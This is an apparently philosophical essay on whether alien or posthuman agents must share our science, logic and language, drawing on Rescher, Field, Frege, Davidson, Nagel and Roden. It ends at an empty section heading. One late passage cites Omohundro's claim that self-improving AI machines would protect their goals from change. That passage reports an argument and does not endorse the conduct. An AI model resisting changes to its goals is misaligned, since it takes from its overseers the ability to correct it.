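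All of this is consistent with premise 1. He accepts that anyone who asks exactly the same question about nature will get the same answer, but he expects aliens to ask different questions in a different order. He is not persuaded by the reply that common problems lead to common solutions, because it depends on the problems being common.

According to Johnston, Whiteson and Warner imagine aliens who might ask different questions from ours: some small enough to meet quantum effects in daily life, some large enough to feel the pull of dark matter, and some so cold that everything around them happens very slowly. These examples show that sciences could start in different places, but they are weaker evidence about where sciences end up, because instruments let inquirers study things they cannot sense. We cannot feel magnetism or radio waves, yet we have a good theory of both. The porpoise example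 also supports Sagan more than Rescher allows. Inquirers need only some overlap between their sciences to have something to discuss, and a human who designs ships would have plenty to discuss with an expert on moving water.

The evidence from human history is mixed. Rescher points out that ancient Greek and ancient Hindu medicine had little in common, although their practitioners had the same kind of body and lived on the same planet. But Whiteson and Warner report that Madhava's school in medieval Kerala developed infinite series and elements of calculus centuries before Newton and Leibniz. Swartz thinks people make too much of such coincidences. Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, but he did not come up with universal gravitation, and mathematicians took about two thousand years to find an alternative to Euclid's geometry. All these people had human brains, so their agreement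 is weak evidence about other kinds of minds, while their disagreements suggest that such minds could differ at least as much.

Rescher also quantifies his objection. He estimates that about ten million planets in the universe have a civilisation with some kind of science. He gives each civilisation a one-in-a-thousand chance of basing its technology on its science and, if it does, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that this technology deals with processes similar enough to those our technology deals with. Multiplying these figures leaves about one civilisation, which would be us. He warns against giving the figures much credence, and the one-in-ten-thousand figure only restates his claim about diversity as a number.

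Rescher thinks that very few alien sciences will study the electromagnetic spectrum. If he is right, we should expect to hear from very few aliens, but any who send us a radio signal will be among the few whose science does. His estimate is therefore a better explanation for silence than a reason to expect that astronomers could not understand a message they received.

### Gravitation without numbers

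Arbib's claim that a technological civilisation must have numbers seems safest in physics, yet *Science Without Numbers* (1980), by the philosopher Hartry Field, states Newton's law of gravitation without them. It is hard to see how this could be done, because under that law the force between two bodies depends on their masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. Field believes that numbers do not exist, and he wanted to show that physics can manage without them.

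The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* explains how Field's theory describes points in space and time directly, using relations such as "*y* is between *x* and *z*" and "*x* is as far from *y* as *z* is from *w*". To say that *z* is twice as far from *x* as *y* is, in the same direction, we can say that *y* is between *x* and *z*, and that *x* is as far from *y* as *y* is from *z*. Field treats mass the same way, by comparing masses with each other.

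He then proved a representation theorem, which shows that the things his theory describes have the same structure as the numerical model in the usual theory. The theorem allows any choice of units, so the same mass can be 5 kilograms or about 11 pounds. He also argued that adding mathematics to number-free statements about the physical world makes the reasoning much shorter but never yields a new conclusion about that world.

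Field's theory is a counterexample to the claim that gravitational physics requires numbers. But it is only one theory, and philosophers disagree about whether his method can work for quantum mechanics, although others have since worked on extending it to general relativity. The theory is also weak evidence about what aliens are likely to do, because Field already had Newton's theory and knew what he had to reproduce. Nobody has shown that a species could discover the law of gravitation by his route, or would tolerate such long derivations if it did.

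The example also stays close to arithmetic. Using only Field's relations, we can mark two points on a line and keep marking points at the same spacing. The marks follow one another as the whole numbers do, so an alien who used Field's theory would be familiar with that structure even if it had no word for "three".

### Translation and working devices

The representation theorem helps Sagan as well as Rescher, because it works as a translation manual. It tells a physicist who uses numbers how to find the counterpart of anything Field's theory says. Other differences in formulation are even easier to bridge. Swartz notes that some nineteenth-century physicists did not treat mass as a basic quantity and defined it by length and time. We can do this by measuring a body's mass by the acceleration *a* that it causes at a distance *r*:

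M = ar².

Acceleration is in metres per second squared, so mass is in cubic metres per second squared. In these units, the Earth's mass is about 3.99 × 10¹⁴. Dividing by the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units, gives 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. An alien without our concept of mass would need only one conversion factor to use our tables.

Swartz's harder case comes from quantum mechanics. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger based a version of the theory on waves and Werner Heisenberg based one on matrices, which are tables of numbers. Swartz imagines one planet that has invented only the wave version and another that has invented only the matrix version. He thinks neither would understand the other, or even realise that it was receiving mathematics. But Schrödinger argued in 1926 that the two versions were equivalent, so a translation exists. He could look for it because he could read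 both theories. A civilisation that receives an unfamiliar theory by radio has to work out what the symbols mean before it can prove anything about them.

Even a perfect translation may not show that two parties think alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute between Charles Chihara and Stewart Shapiro. Chihara replaced talk of sets with talk of sentences that someone could construct. Shapiro found a way to turn each theorem of one theory into a theorem of the other, and concluded that the theories differ only in notation. Chihara replied that the paired sentences still mean different things, since one requires sets to exist and the other doesn't. If Chihara is right, we could match every sentence in an alien textbook with one of our own and still be wrong about what its writers believe exists.

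Many theories cannot be translated into each other in this way. The theory of humours, for example, is not equivalent to the theory of bacteria, because the two make different predictions. In such cases, a defender of shared physics can appeal to working devices. People can hold almost any theory if they never test it, but transmitters designed from a badly mistaken theory will fail.

Rescher answers this too, arguing that nature must tolerate error, since creatures that died at their first mistake would never learn. A thirsty man who mistakes white grape juice for lemonade still quenches his thirst. In the same way, a device can work even though the theory behind it is false, as long as the errors don't affect what the device has to do.

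Devices differ in how much error they tolerate. The pulses in our example are a few hertz wide. If they arrive at 1.4 billion hertz, a typical frequency for a SETI search, the sender has to keep the frequency steady to within a few parts in a billion, which leaves far less room for error than brewing beer does. The sender's equipment must therefore behave very precisely, but the sender's explanation of how it works is much less constrained. Many of the physicists who first worked with radio wrongly believed that the waves travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, yet their equipment worked. We agree with them that frequency multiplied by wavelength gives the speed of light, even though we disagree about what the waves are.

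Rescher and Sagan are closer on this point than they first appear. Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, accepts that an alien science would deal with the same world as ours but denies that it must use the same concepts. So the astronomers have good reason to think that they and their sender share a subject matter, including the frequency of the signal itself. They have much less reason to think that the sender divides that subject matter into waves, charges and masses, or would recognise a message about any one of them.

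## Whether a wholly alien thought or language is possible

Rescher explains the theory of humours in modern English, and readers new to the theory can follow him. Some philosophers think this is no accident. They think we could never discover a mind whose thoughts were wholly closed to us, because anything we had reason to call a thought or a sentence would already have much in common with ours. If they are right, some common structure follows from what it is to be a thinker or a speaker, and step 3 of the argument from agency does not have to rely on scarce resources or shared physics.

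### Frege's logical aliens

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the question in 1893, in the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. He was attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people happen to think. The law of identity, for example, is that every object is identical with itself, which is not a claim about people or about any particular time. If psychologism were correct, Frege argued, the law would really be that people in 1893 cannot take an object to be different from itself, and that could stop being true in 1894.

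A believer in psychologism has to allow that we might meet beings who think by other laws and who deny, for example, that a stone is identical to itself. The believer would say that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege thought we would have found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, objects that the aliens' judgements in the believer's report must either conflict with ours or merely differ from them. If they conflict, the aliens are denying something we assert, and we can recognise a denial only by applying our logic to both sides. If they merely differ, as the moos of two cows can differ without contradicting each other, we have no reason to think that the aliens are reasoning at all.

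Evidence for an alien logic is surprisingly hard to describe. Suppose a visitor looks at a full fuel tank and says a sentence that we translate as "the tank is full". It then repeats the sentence with the extra word *nuk*, which we have been translating as "not". It does this with every full tank and never with an empty one. We have probably mistranslated *nuk*, since it is much simpler to suppose that the word means something like "certainly" than that the visitor believes contradictions.

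Conant thinks it goes too far even to conclude from this argument that illogical thought is impossible. To judge that something is impossible, we have to understand what it would be, and the argument was supposed to show that we don't understand what illogical thought would be. Frege compared sentences that only seem to express thoughts to stage thunder, which is not a kind of thunder. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Conant treats "logically alien thought" as a phrase to which nobody has yet given a meaning, so there is no possibility for us to accept or reject.

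This makes it hard for the argument from agency to rely on Conant. Step 3 requires a positive claim about what all agents share, but someone who fully accepts Conant's view cannot claim that "every mind must think by our logic", because he believes that what this claim denies has no content.

René Descartes would have disagreed with both Frege and Conant. He held that God could have made contradictions true, although our minds cannot grasp how. He compared such truths to a mountain, which we can touch but cannot put our arms around. An alien logic might likewise be something we know to be possible but cannot think in. Conant objects that if the aliens' thoughts have none of the features by which we recognise logic, it is unclear why we should call what they have "a logic" at all.

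The history of geometry offers Descartes some support. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that travelling in a straight line and arriving back at the start had seemed inconceivable until physicists adopted geometries in which this can happen. But people could learn the new geometry, and they then understood what they had rejected. Conant can accept cases like this, because he claims only that we have so far failed to give "logically alien thought" a meaning.

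*Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?* (Bueno 2023) discusses a related distinction drawn by the philosopher Barry Stroud. Even if nobody can think without the laws of logic, it does not follow that the laws could not have been different. So Frege could be right about what thinking requires without having refuted Descartes.

### How much logic a thinker needs

A thinker may not need very much of our logic. The philosopher Graham Priest holds that some contradictions are true, and other philosophers understand him well enough to argue with him. Standard logic seems to leave no room for his position, because it lets us derive anything from a single contradiction:

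1. Suppose that A is true and that not-A is true as well.
2. Since A is true, "A or B" is true, whatever B is.
3. Since not-A is true, A cannot be what makes "A or B" true, so B must be true.

In classical logic, someone who accepts that a transmitter is both on and not on also has to accept that the moon is made of salt. If the transmitter is on, then either it is on or the moon is made of salt. Since the transmitter is also not on, the moon must be made of salt. Paraconsistent logics reject this last step because, if a statement can be both true and false, the truth of its negation does not rule it out.

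Bueno argues that logical aliens are either unproblematic or impossible for us to recognise as logical. Beings who reasoned paraconsistently would presumably be unproblematic, since humans have already worked out how to reason that way. Putnam proposed that nobody could rationally give up a much weaker law than non-contradiction, which is that not every statement is both true and false. Someone who rejected even that would tell us nothing by announcing that a transmitter was on, because they would be equally willing to say that it was off. This is a reason to expect some logic in anyone who has something to say, but it falls far short of showing that they would share the logic we teach.

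Some readers doubt that Frege denied his aliens could think. He distinguishes laws that describe what happens, such as the laws of physics, from laws that prescribe what ought to happen, and he calls the laws of logic laws of thought only in the second sense. On this reading, a being can break the laws of logic and still be thinking, just as someone who breaks the speed limit is still driving. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker accordingly take the aliens to be thinkers, though very bad ones. This reading has some textual support, because Frege writes that we can suppose there are beings who reject the law of identity, but not that they are right to do so.

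Ordinary mistakes are also evidence against the idea that all thinking obeys logic. As Bueno notes, people commit fallacies, and we understand their thoughts well enough to identify their errors. But if logic is only a norm, an alien could still be a thinker however systematically it violated logic, so the norm would not guarantee any common structure.

Another view is that thinkers can break the laws of logic but must recognise them as a standard. A chess player who moves a knight illegally but takes the move back when someone objects is still playing chess, while someone who sees no difference between legal and illegal moves is doing something else. This carries over well to reasoning, where we expect people to make mistakes but also to care when we point them out. Freudenthal's dialogues include wrong answers and a word that marks them as wrong. The astronomers could look for a signal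 with that pattern, which would be some evidence that the sender had a standard of correctness.

All of this applies only to thinkers, and from the transmitter we know only that the sender can build things. It is easy to deny that Conant's cows are expressing an alien logic, because all they do is moo and eat grass. But suppose we could find no logical structure in some creatures' sounds, and they then built a radio telescope. Denying that they were thinkers in Frege's sense would not explain how they built it or what they had in common with us.

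### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974) asks a similar question about language in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Philosophers often describe a conceptual scheme as a system of categories that a person, culture or species uses to organise experience. Two schemes could supposedly differ so much that beliefs held in one would have no counterparts in the other. Davidson suspects that this idea seems intelligible only because the usual examples are mild. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Kuhn uses the language of scientists working after a revolution to describe the science that preceded it.

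To decide when two conceptual schemes differ, Davidson treats a scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another, because people who speak different languages can share a scheme if there is a way to translate between them. A completely alien scheme would be a language we could not translate any significant part of.

One quick argument against the possibility of a wholly alien language is that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. If a creature's sounds never match up with anything, we have as much reason to call them noise as to call them an untranslatable language. Davidson accepts the conclusion but finds this argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language.

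Davidson also considers whether a chain of translators could connect us to a language we cannot translate. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, although we could not. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but if their reports about Plutonian made no sense to us, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

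His main argument concerns whether we could recognise a language by what it does, without translating it. People who believe in conceptual schemes usually say that a language organises or fits either the world or our experience. Organising requires several things to organise. We can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but we would be baffled if someone told us to leave them alone and organise the closet itself. If we can tell that a language sorts the things in the world, we must already have picked out some things that both we and its speakers recognise, so the language is not completely alien.

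Fitting turns out to mean being true. A theory that fitted all the evidence there could ever be would, according to Davidson, simply be a true theory. So an alien scheme would be a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language. For each sentence *s* of the language, the theory must entail a statement of the form

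*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. With an untranslatable sentence, we would have nothing to put in place of *p*. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to languages, independently of translation, and so "largely true but not translatable" gives us no usable description of an alien scheme.

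This step is open to doubt, because we often apply the word "true" to things we cannot translate. Someone who knows no Finnish can believe that everything in a Finnish encyclopedia is true, and the astronomers could wonder, before decoding the next message, whether it will be true. Davidson can reply that other people can translate Finnish, but it is hard to see why our understanding of "true" should depend on their ability to do so. Tarski's test checks whether a theory of truth for a particular language is adequate, and it may not cover everything we mean by "true".

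### Interpreting an unknown sentence

Davidson next considers languages that we can translate only in part, so he has to explain how translation gets started. In radical interpretation, we have to work out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour and surroundings alone. We cannot work out the meanings first, because what people say depends on what they believe, or the beliefs first, because we learn about most of them from what people say. Davidson therefore starts with which sentences the speaker holds true, since we might be able to observe this before knowing either.

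Imagine that a visitor settles on a hillside and sometimes says *vel ossa*, apparently sincerely. After a month, we notice that it says this whenever a cloud covers the sun. Clouds also make the hillside colder, so the phrase might be about temperature, but on a cold, clear morning the visitor rejects it. Our first attempt at a translation is therefore:

*Vel ossa* is true if and only if a cloud is covering the sun.

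One afternoon an airship passes in front of the sun, and the visitor says *vel ossa*. The visitor may have mistaken the airship for a cloud, or the phrase may mean only that something is covering the sun. If the visitor had a clear view and has never confused airships with clouds before, we should probably change the translation.

The visitor's behaviour alone does not rule out stranger translations. *Vel ossa* could mean "the sun is shining on us" if the visitor is wrong about the sun every time it says this. If we can attribute as many false beliefs as we like, we can make any sentence mean anything. We therefore have to assume that the visitor is mostly right about its surroundings and mostly consistent. This is Davidson's principle of charity. He insists that it is "not an option" we can decline, because without it we could not begin to translate.

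We use the same method on our friends. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome "yawl". Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word differently than to have misjudged the mast's position. Charity lets us locate a disagreement by treating most of his other beliefs as correct, without requiring us to agree with him about everything.

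Freudenthal's receivers rely on charity when they assume that the sender's sums are right. But charity can't help them choose between the two readings of POF and RIK, because the first message is true under both. On the hillside we could wait for an airship, or arrange for one, but the receivers can't see what the sender is responding to, so they have to rely on further sentences.

Davidson argues that when we interpret a language and understand most of it but are puzzled by one sentence, we can explain the difficulty by a difference in either concepts or beliefs, and no evidence can force us to choose between them. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

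Davidson denies that step 3 shows that all speakers share a single scheme. He argues that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes are different, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same. His more limited claim is that anyone we succeed in interpreting will turn out to be right, by our standards, about most of what we discuss. That would give us plenty of common ground with the visitor on the hillside, but it leaves open how many of the universe's transmitter-builders we could interpret.

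### Nine-year-olds and Martians

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel objects to the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, and he counts Davidson among its supporters. Nagel argues that the case for this view proves too much, because reasoning of the same form would establish something we know to be false. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines this objection.

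Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never grasp some of the truths that we can, including many in mathematics. One of them could argue, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths that nobody like them could ever express. The conclusion would be false, because we can express such truths. There might be beings as far above us as we are above these people, so we should not trust the argument when we make it ourselves.

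Edward finds this unconvincing. The example of the nine-year-olds explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, but Nagel's opponents already know that they are rejecting the natural view, and they claim to have reasons, which Nagel does not examine. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why it is intuitive to believe in free will. The complaint is fair, but a counterexample can show that an argument fails before anyone has identified the faulty premise. Nagel's reply therefore depends on whether the nine-year-olds really are a counterexample.

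The nine-year-olds threaten the claim, which both Nagel and Edward attribute to Davidson, that any truth expressible in another language is also expressible in ours. They are not a counterexample to his weaker claim about complete failures of translation, because they share words such as "bread", "rain" and "under" with us. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of a failure of translation that is "local enough", because the rest of the language provides a background.

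Davidson does not specify how local a failure of translation must be. Suppose we could translate only a tenth of what some aliens said. We might be able to talk with them about the weather but understand nothing they cared about. That would satisfy Davidson's requirement of a shared background, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped to learn from them.

Edward's own example is a child who knows the rules of chess but cannot follow an explanation of how one player can force checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept used in the explanation, such as those of a king and a move, but has difficulty combining them. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways to play the seven turns up to the winning side's fourth move. A truth can therefore be expressible in our concepts but too complicated for us to understand.

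Edward uses this gap to defend Davidson. Even if we could express every alien truth in our language, it would not follow that we could conceive of everything that exists, so Davidson need not hold the view that Nagel attacks. But this defence does little to help someone who wants to communicate, because the astronomers would be little better off with a complete translation of a message if no human could understand it.

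Timothy Williamson made a similar objection in 1987, using cats instead of children. Mantykoski (2006) sets it out in *Untranslatable Languages* and defends Davidson against it. Williamson thinks it likely that cats have some simple thoughts but that their brains prevent them from thinking about complex numbers. He infers that creatures could evolve whose thoughts were as inaccessible to us as ours are to cats. In his story, Martians who speak fluent English tell us that English has equivalents only for their more "jejune" expressions. Human languages might match a small part of Martian, and we might not recognise the rest as language.

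Williamson concludes that Davidson faces a dilemma. If only what humans can express counts as true, then truth depends on human abilities. If truth does not depend on our abilities, but we can still express all of it, then speakers of human languages are potentially omniscient. Mantykoski accepts the second option and regards it as harmless, because people could be able to learn everything in principle and still lack the intelligence to do it in practice.

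Mantykoski's first reply to the Martian example is that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality does not. Davidson denied that creatures without language have thoughts. If he was right, cats, humans and Martians do not fall on a single scale, because humans and Martians use language and cats do not. The Martians could add their own words to English, just as mathematicians have added "Hausdorff space", a term that many English speakers will never understand. We could learn the Martians' words in principle, even if most of them proved too difficult in practice.

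This reply depends on the claim that cats have no thoughts, which many people who study animals would reject. It is also less effective against Nagel than against Williamson, because Nagel's nine-year-olds can talk and are rational, but still can't understand everything we say.

The comparison with "Hausdorff space" has a weakness too. The term belongs to English partly because some English speakers know what it means. If no human could understand a Martian word, adding it to our dictionaries would not help us. Mantykoski could say that humans with better brains would understand it, but by the same reasoning, cats with better brains could learn English. A language we could learn only by becoming a different sort of creature is closed to us in the relevant sense.

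A more useful example from Mantykoski is a community of colour-blind people who have one word, "gred", for both red and green things. They cannot see the difference, but they could come to believe in it by noticing how good other people are at finding strawberries in a field. So we can have evidence for a distinction we cannot perceive.

We could have similar evidence about a language. Suppose a Martian inspects a machine and makes sounds. A second Martian, in a sealed room, hears the sounds and builds a working copy of the machine without ever having seen it. If they did this with a hundred different machines, we would have strong evidence that the sounds carried detailed information, even if we had not translated any of them. We could also learn to trust Davidson's Saturnians if the predictions they claimed to have translated from Plutonian kept coming true.

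Davidson could reply that carrying information is not the same as speaking, since a cable between two computers carries information too. But if the second Martian sometimes stopped, made a sound, heard an answer and then corrected its work, it would be hard to say what speech has that this exchange lacks. This is not quite a counterexample to Davidson, because it shows only that we have not translated the language, not that nobody could. Archaeologists similarly regard Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, as writing although nobody can read it. Still, the Martian case shows that we can have good evidence of a language without translating it, which the quick argument seemed to deny.

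### Whether a superlanguage is a language

Mantykoski also considers a more extreme interpretation of the Martians, in which they have a "superlanguage" that stands to language as language stands to the ways people interact with their pets. They could speak to us in English but would use the superlanguage among themselves, and we could no more imagine it than a cat can imagine English. Mantykoski replies that a superlanguage would not be a language, because it would not express truths and nobody could learn it by working out what its speakers held true. It might express "supertruths" in "superconcepts", but Davidson made no claims about those.

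A cat would be wrong to think of human language as a richer form of purring, and we might be making the same mistake if we pictured the superlanguage as English with harder words. So someone who claims that the Martians have thoughts we can't think should explain why "thought" is the right word for what they have.

As an answer to Williamson, however, it mostly changes the labels. He asked whether there could be minds that understood and communicated things closed to us. Mantykoski allows that there might be, but defines "language" so that every language is translatable, and then calls what these minds have by other names. If the signal from the star were in a superlanguage, the astronomers would still be unable to interpret it. The argument from agency would also fail for that sender, since it would have goals and a transmitter but would not communicate in a form we could learn.

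The choice of label can also do harm. Kenan's *Davidson on the Possibility of Dialogue*, which draws on science fiction about first contact, argues that the question of who gets acknowledged as a speaker has been neglected. Kenan traces the resemblance between these stories and Davidson's philosophy to a common source in colonial encounters. An interpreter who treats failure to understand as evidence that there is nothing to understand may blame the other party for the interpreter's own lack of patience or skill. Davidson's argument does not justify giving up early, but the quick version could easily encourage it.

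### Understanding through shared action

Medina (2003), in *On being "Other-minded"*, criticises the Davidsonian view for ruling out logical aliens, beings whose actions and utterances are unintelligible to us, before we have met any. He argues that the view has cognitivist and objectivist biases that distort its account of communication. He draws instead on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to base intelligibility on action and social life. On this account, what we can understand depends on context and has no limits that we could know in advance.

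Two crews with no common language might need to lift a fallen mast. One crew heaves, rests and heaves again, and the other picks up the rhythm. If somebody grunts before each heave, both crews soon treat the grunt as a signal. It would be hard to say whether the grunt means "now", "lift" or "we are ready", and the crews do not need to decide, because the mast goes up whichever it means. In Davidson's method, by contrast, the interpreter looks for sentences the speaker holds true and tries to say under what conditions they would be true.

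Davidson could reply that the crews are already being charitable, since each assumes that the other can see the mast and wants it raised. That seems right, but they need to assume much less than an interpreter translating a whole language. However, a rider can coordinate with a horse in much the same way, and nobody expects that to lead to a discussion of arithmetic. An account of how joint action leads to discussion of things that are not present would have to add a good deal to the example.

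Medina's approach also gives up the guarantee that attracted people to Davidson's. It sets no limits in advance on what we can understand, but it also doesn't assure us that we will understand any particular being. Success depends on what the two parties manage to do together. The crews can correct a badly timed heave within seconds because they are holding the same mast. The astronomers and their sender are too far apart to correct each other in this way.

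## The view that no single account covers every agent

Medina sets no limit in advance on what we could understand, and the philosopher David Roden sets none on how strange an agent could be. If Roden is right, we cannot say what an agent must have in common with us until we meet it, and step 2 of the argument from agency has no support.

Roden writes mainly about posthumans, beings that descend from humans or human technology but have come to act outside human society. None exists yet, and they might be machines, altered humans or something nobody has thought of. He accepts, in a passage quoted in Synthetic Zero's *Dark Posthumanism* (2016), that independence from us would not by itself make them unintelligible, but he thinks some of them could be. His reasons apply at least as well to aliens, who would not have come from humans or human technology at all.

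### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

The view that Roden opposes is bounded posthumanism, which holds that any future agent must meet the conditions of human agency. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. All agents satisfy certain conditions on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these conditions apply to all agents.
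3. Humans know that they are agents, so humans can work this out.
4. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
5. So humans can work out that posthumans would satisfy the same conditions.

If we replace "posthumans" with "builders of transmitters", this becomes an argument for step 2 that we could complete without astronomical observations. The conditions for agency can be demanding. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann holds that an agent must be able to reflect on itself as a member of a community, which implies that every posthuman would be social and probably have a language. Wennemann derives this from a definition, whereas Dunér reaches a similar conclusion about aliens from the size of engineering projects.

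Unbounded posthumanism holds that we cannot know any such conditions in advance. Posthumans might be talkative and sociable, but we would have to make some, or become posthuman ourselves, to find out. This is a claim about our knowledge, and it could be true even if all agents were very similar. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) sometimes makes the stronger claim that no theory of agency could apply to all agents. His arguments support the weaker claim better, because failing to find a feature that all agents share does not show that there isn't one.

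### Interpreters and inner experience

Roden argues against the second premise. He considers whether humans could discover the conditions that all agents must meet by thinking about what it takes to interpret someone or by examining their own experience.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if an interpreter can predict its behaviour by assuming it has the ones it ought to have in its situation. The philosopher Robert Brandom objects that an interpreter must already have thoughts, so Dennett's account relies on an interpreter it does not explain.

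Brandom tries to fill the gap with social norms. On his account, statements get their meaning from a practice in which people treat each other's statements as permitted or forbidden, and thoughts depend on that practice. He therefore has to describe how the practice began without assuming that the first participants had thoughts. One of his examples is a ticket-taker who makes a ticket count as permission to enter by letting in people who hand one over.

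Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, replies that this behaviour fits too many rules. If only locals have turned up so far, the ticket-taker might be following the rule "admit anyone with a ticket" or the rule "admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles of here". The rule might even be to admit nobody, in which case the ticket-taker keeps making mistakes. Brandom makes the same kind of objection to philosophers who identify rules with regular behaviour. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly like someone whose rule gives the usual sum for those numbers and 5 for everything else.

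We could say that the ticket-taker's rule is whichever one a competent interpreter would find, but that again relies on an unexplained interpreter. Roden concludes that accounts based on interpretation are "unilluminating", not that they are false. If "interpretable" means interpretable by humans, the condition describes what humans can understand. If it means interpretable by any possible mind, we can't apply the condition without first knowing what minds are possible.

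This is a good objection to using interpretation as a test for all agents. It is weaker against Davidson's narrower claim about the speakers we succeed in interpreting, because we know who interprets them.

The other method comes from phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl thought we could find in our own experience the structure that any experience of a world must have, including a flow of time. Roden (2013), in *Nature's Dark Domain*, replies that some of our experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives us little or no understanding of it. We can see that two very similar reds differ when they are side by side, but we can't remember the difference well enough to recognise either shade the next day. Time seems to flow continuously, but we can't attend to it at the ever finer intervals needed to know that it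 does. A film also seems continuous, although it consists of 24 still pictures a second.

If we cannot tell by introspection how our own experience of time works, we cannot claim that every mind must experience time the same way. Roden (2014) concludes in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* that evidence could overturn any claim about what thinking and agency require.

Both of Roden's reasons concern what we can learn by reflecting on our own practices and experience. Minsky's economics principle does not rely on such reflection, since it starts from limits on space, time and materials. A mathematical proof that anything able to perform certain tasks must contain certain information would not rely on it either. Someone could therefore accept everything Roden says about interpreters and introspection and still defend step 2 on these grounds.

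### An agent that can rebuild itself

To show how strange an agent might be, Roden describes a hyperplastic agent. It can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without ceasing to be an agent or losing the ability to make more changes. Suppose the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to break the connection, but a hyperplastic agent would find and rewire the pathways responsible.

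Roden argues in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* that such an agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. He takes a premise from Davidson, who held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws link mental descriptions to physical ones. In Roden's example, seeing blood in the kitchen causes Helen to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Some strict law covers these two events under a physical description, but no strict law links blood to beliefs about murder. Davidson's reason is that we attribute beliefs by making the best overall sense of a person. If we learned that Helen was rehearsing a play, we might decide that she had never believed in the murder, without learning anything new about her brain.

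The argument then goes as follows:

1. A hyperplastic agent has an agenda for changing itself, which includes staying alive and staying hyperplastic.
2. Each of its beliefs and desires is a physical state, and it can alter any of these states so that the belief or desire is gone.
3. Because no strict laws link the physical to the mental, it cannot reliably infer what it will believe or want after a physical change.
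4. Rough generalisations from experience don't help. They work for humans because our basic design stays much the same, but a hyperplastic agent's design can change.
5. It therefore cannot assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because its next alteration might remove the belief whatever the evidence.
6. So it cannot use talk of beliefs and desires to predict itself or plan its alterations, and must describe its agenda in other terms.

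Roden adds that the same problem would prevent anyone else from using beliefs and desires to predict the agent. Davidson's principle of charity would not help, because it too relies on attributing beliefs. We could understand hyperplastic agents only by giving up the concepts we use to understand ourselves. Roden leaves open the possibility that beings unlike us could interpret these agents in some other way.

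Point 3 is the easiest to resist, because an inference can be reliable without a strict law behind it. No strict law links aspirin to the relief of headaches, but people with headaches have good reason to take it. Davidson denied that there were strict laws linking brains and beliefs, but rougher generalisations could still hold. Roden's example seems to need such generalisations, because the agent could not find the pathways that carry its memories of milk unless it knew which physical states go with which memories. If it knows enough to remove those memories, it can also predict that it won't have them tomorrow.

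Roden's answer is point 4, but an agent that can change any part of itself doesn't have to change every part. A novelist is free to delete any sentence of a manuscript but can still predict quite accurately what will be in it tomorrow, because the novelist decides what to delete. A hyperplastic agent could alter itself a little at a time, keep a record of its old wiring, and restore it if the result was bad. Between alterations, its beliefs could be as stable as ours.

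It would also have a reason to keep its goals unchanged. Roden took the idea of hyperplasticity from Steve Omohundro's 2008 essay on self-improving machines, *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argued that such machines would try to protect their goals from change, because a machine that stopped wanting something would be less likely to bring it about. Such an agent might rebuild its whole body and still want the same things, which would greatly help an interpreter.

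Davidson's premise is also open to challenge. Roden assumes it for the sake of argument and notes that some philosophers reject it. He also says that perhaps no science has the closed, exceptionless laws that Davidson found missing in psychology. If so, the agent's physical predictions would be rough too, and the lack of strict laws could not explain why it should give up psychology and keep physics.

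In the 2018 paper, Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours. He offers the example as "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our idea of agency may not apply to beings very different from us. The example works reasonably well as a warning. Roden argues elsewhere that we have no reason to think every agent must be a "subject of discourse", and the hyperplastic agent gives some idea of what an exception might be like.

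However, this agent has much of the structure that step 2 requires. To carry out its agenda, it has to represent its present physical state and work out the effects of possible changes, so it would know a good deal of physics even if it had no word for "belief". The example is therefore better evidence against the claim that all agents understand themselves as we do than against the claim that all agents represent the effects of their actions.

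Hyperplastic senders would also have to keep something constant to teach us anything. A course like Lincos works only if RIK means the same thing in the last lesson as in the first. Hundreds of lessons that used the word consistently would give the astronomers evidence that the sender had stayed stable in at least that respect, however much it could have changed.

### Storms, purposes and technology

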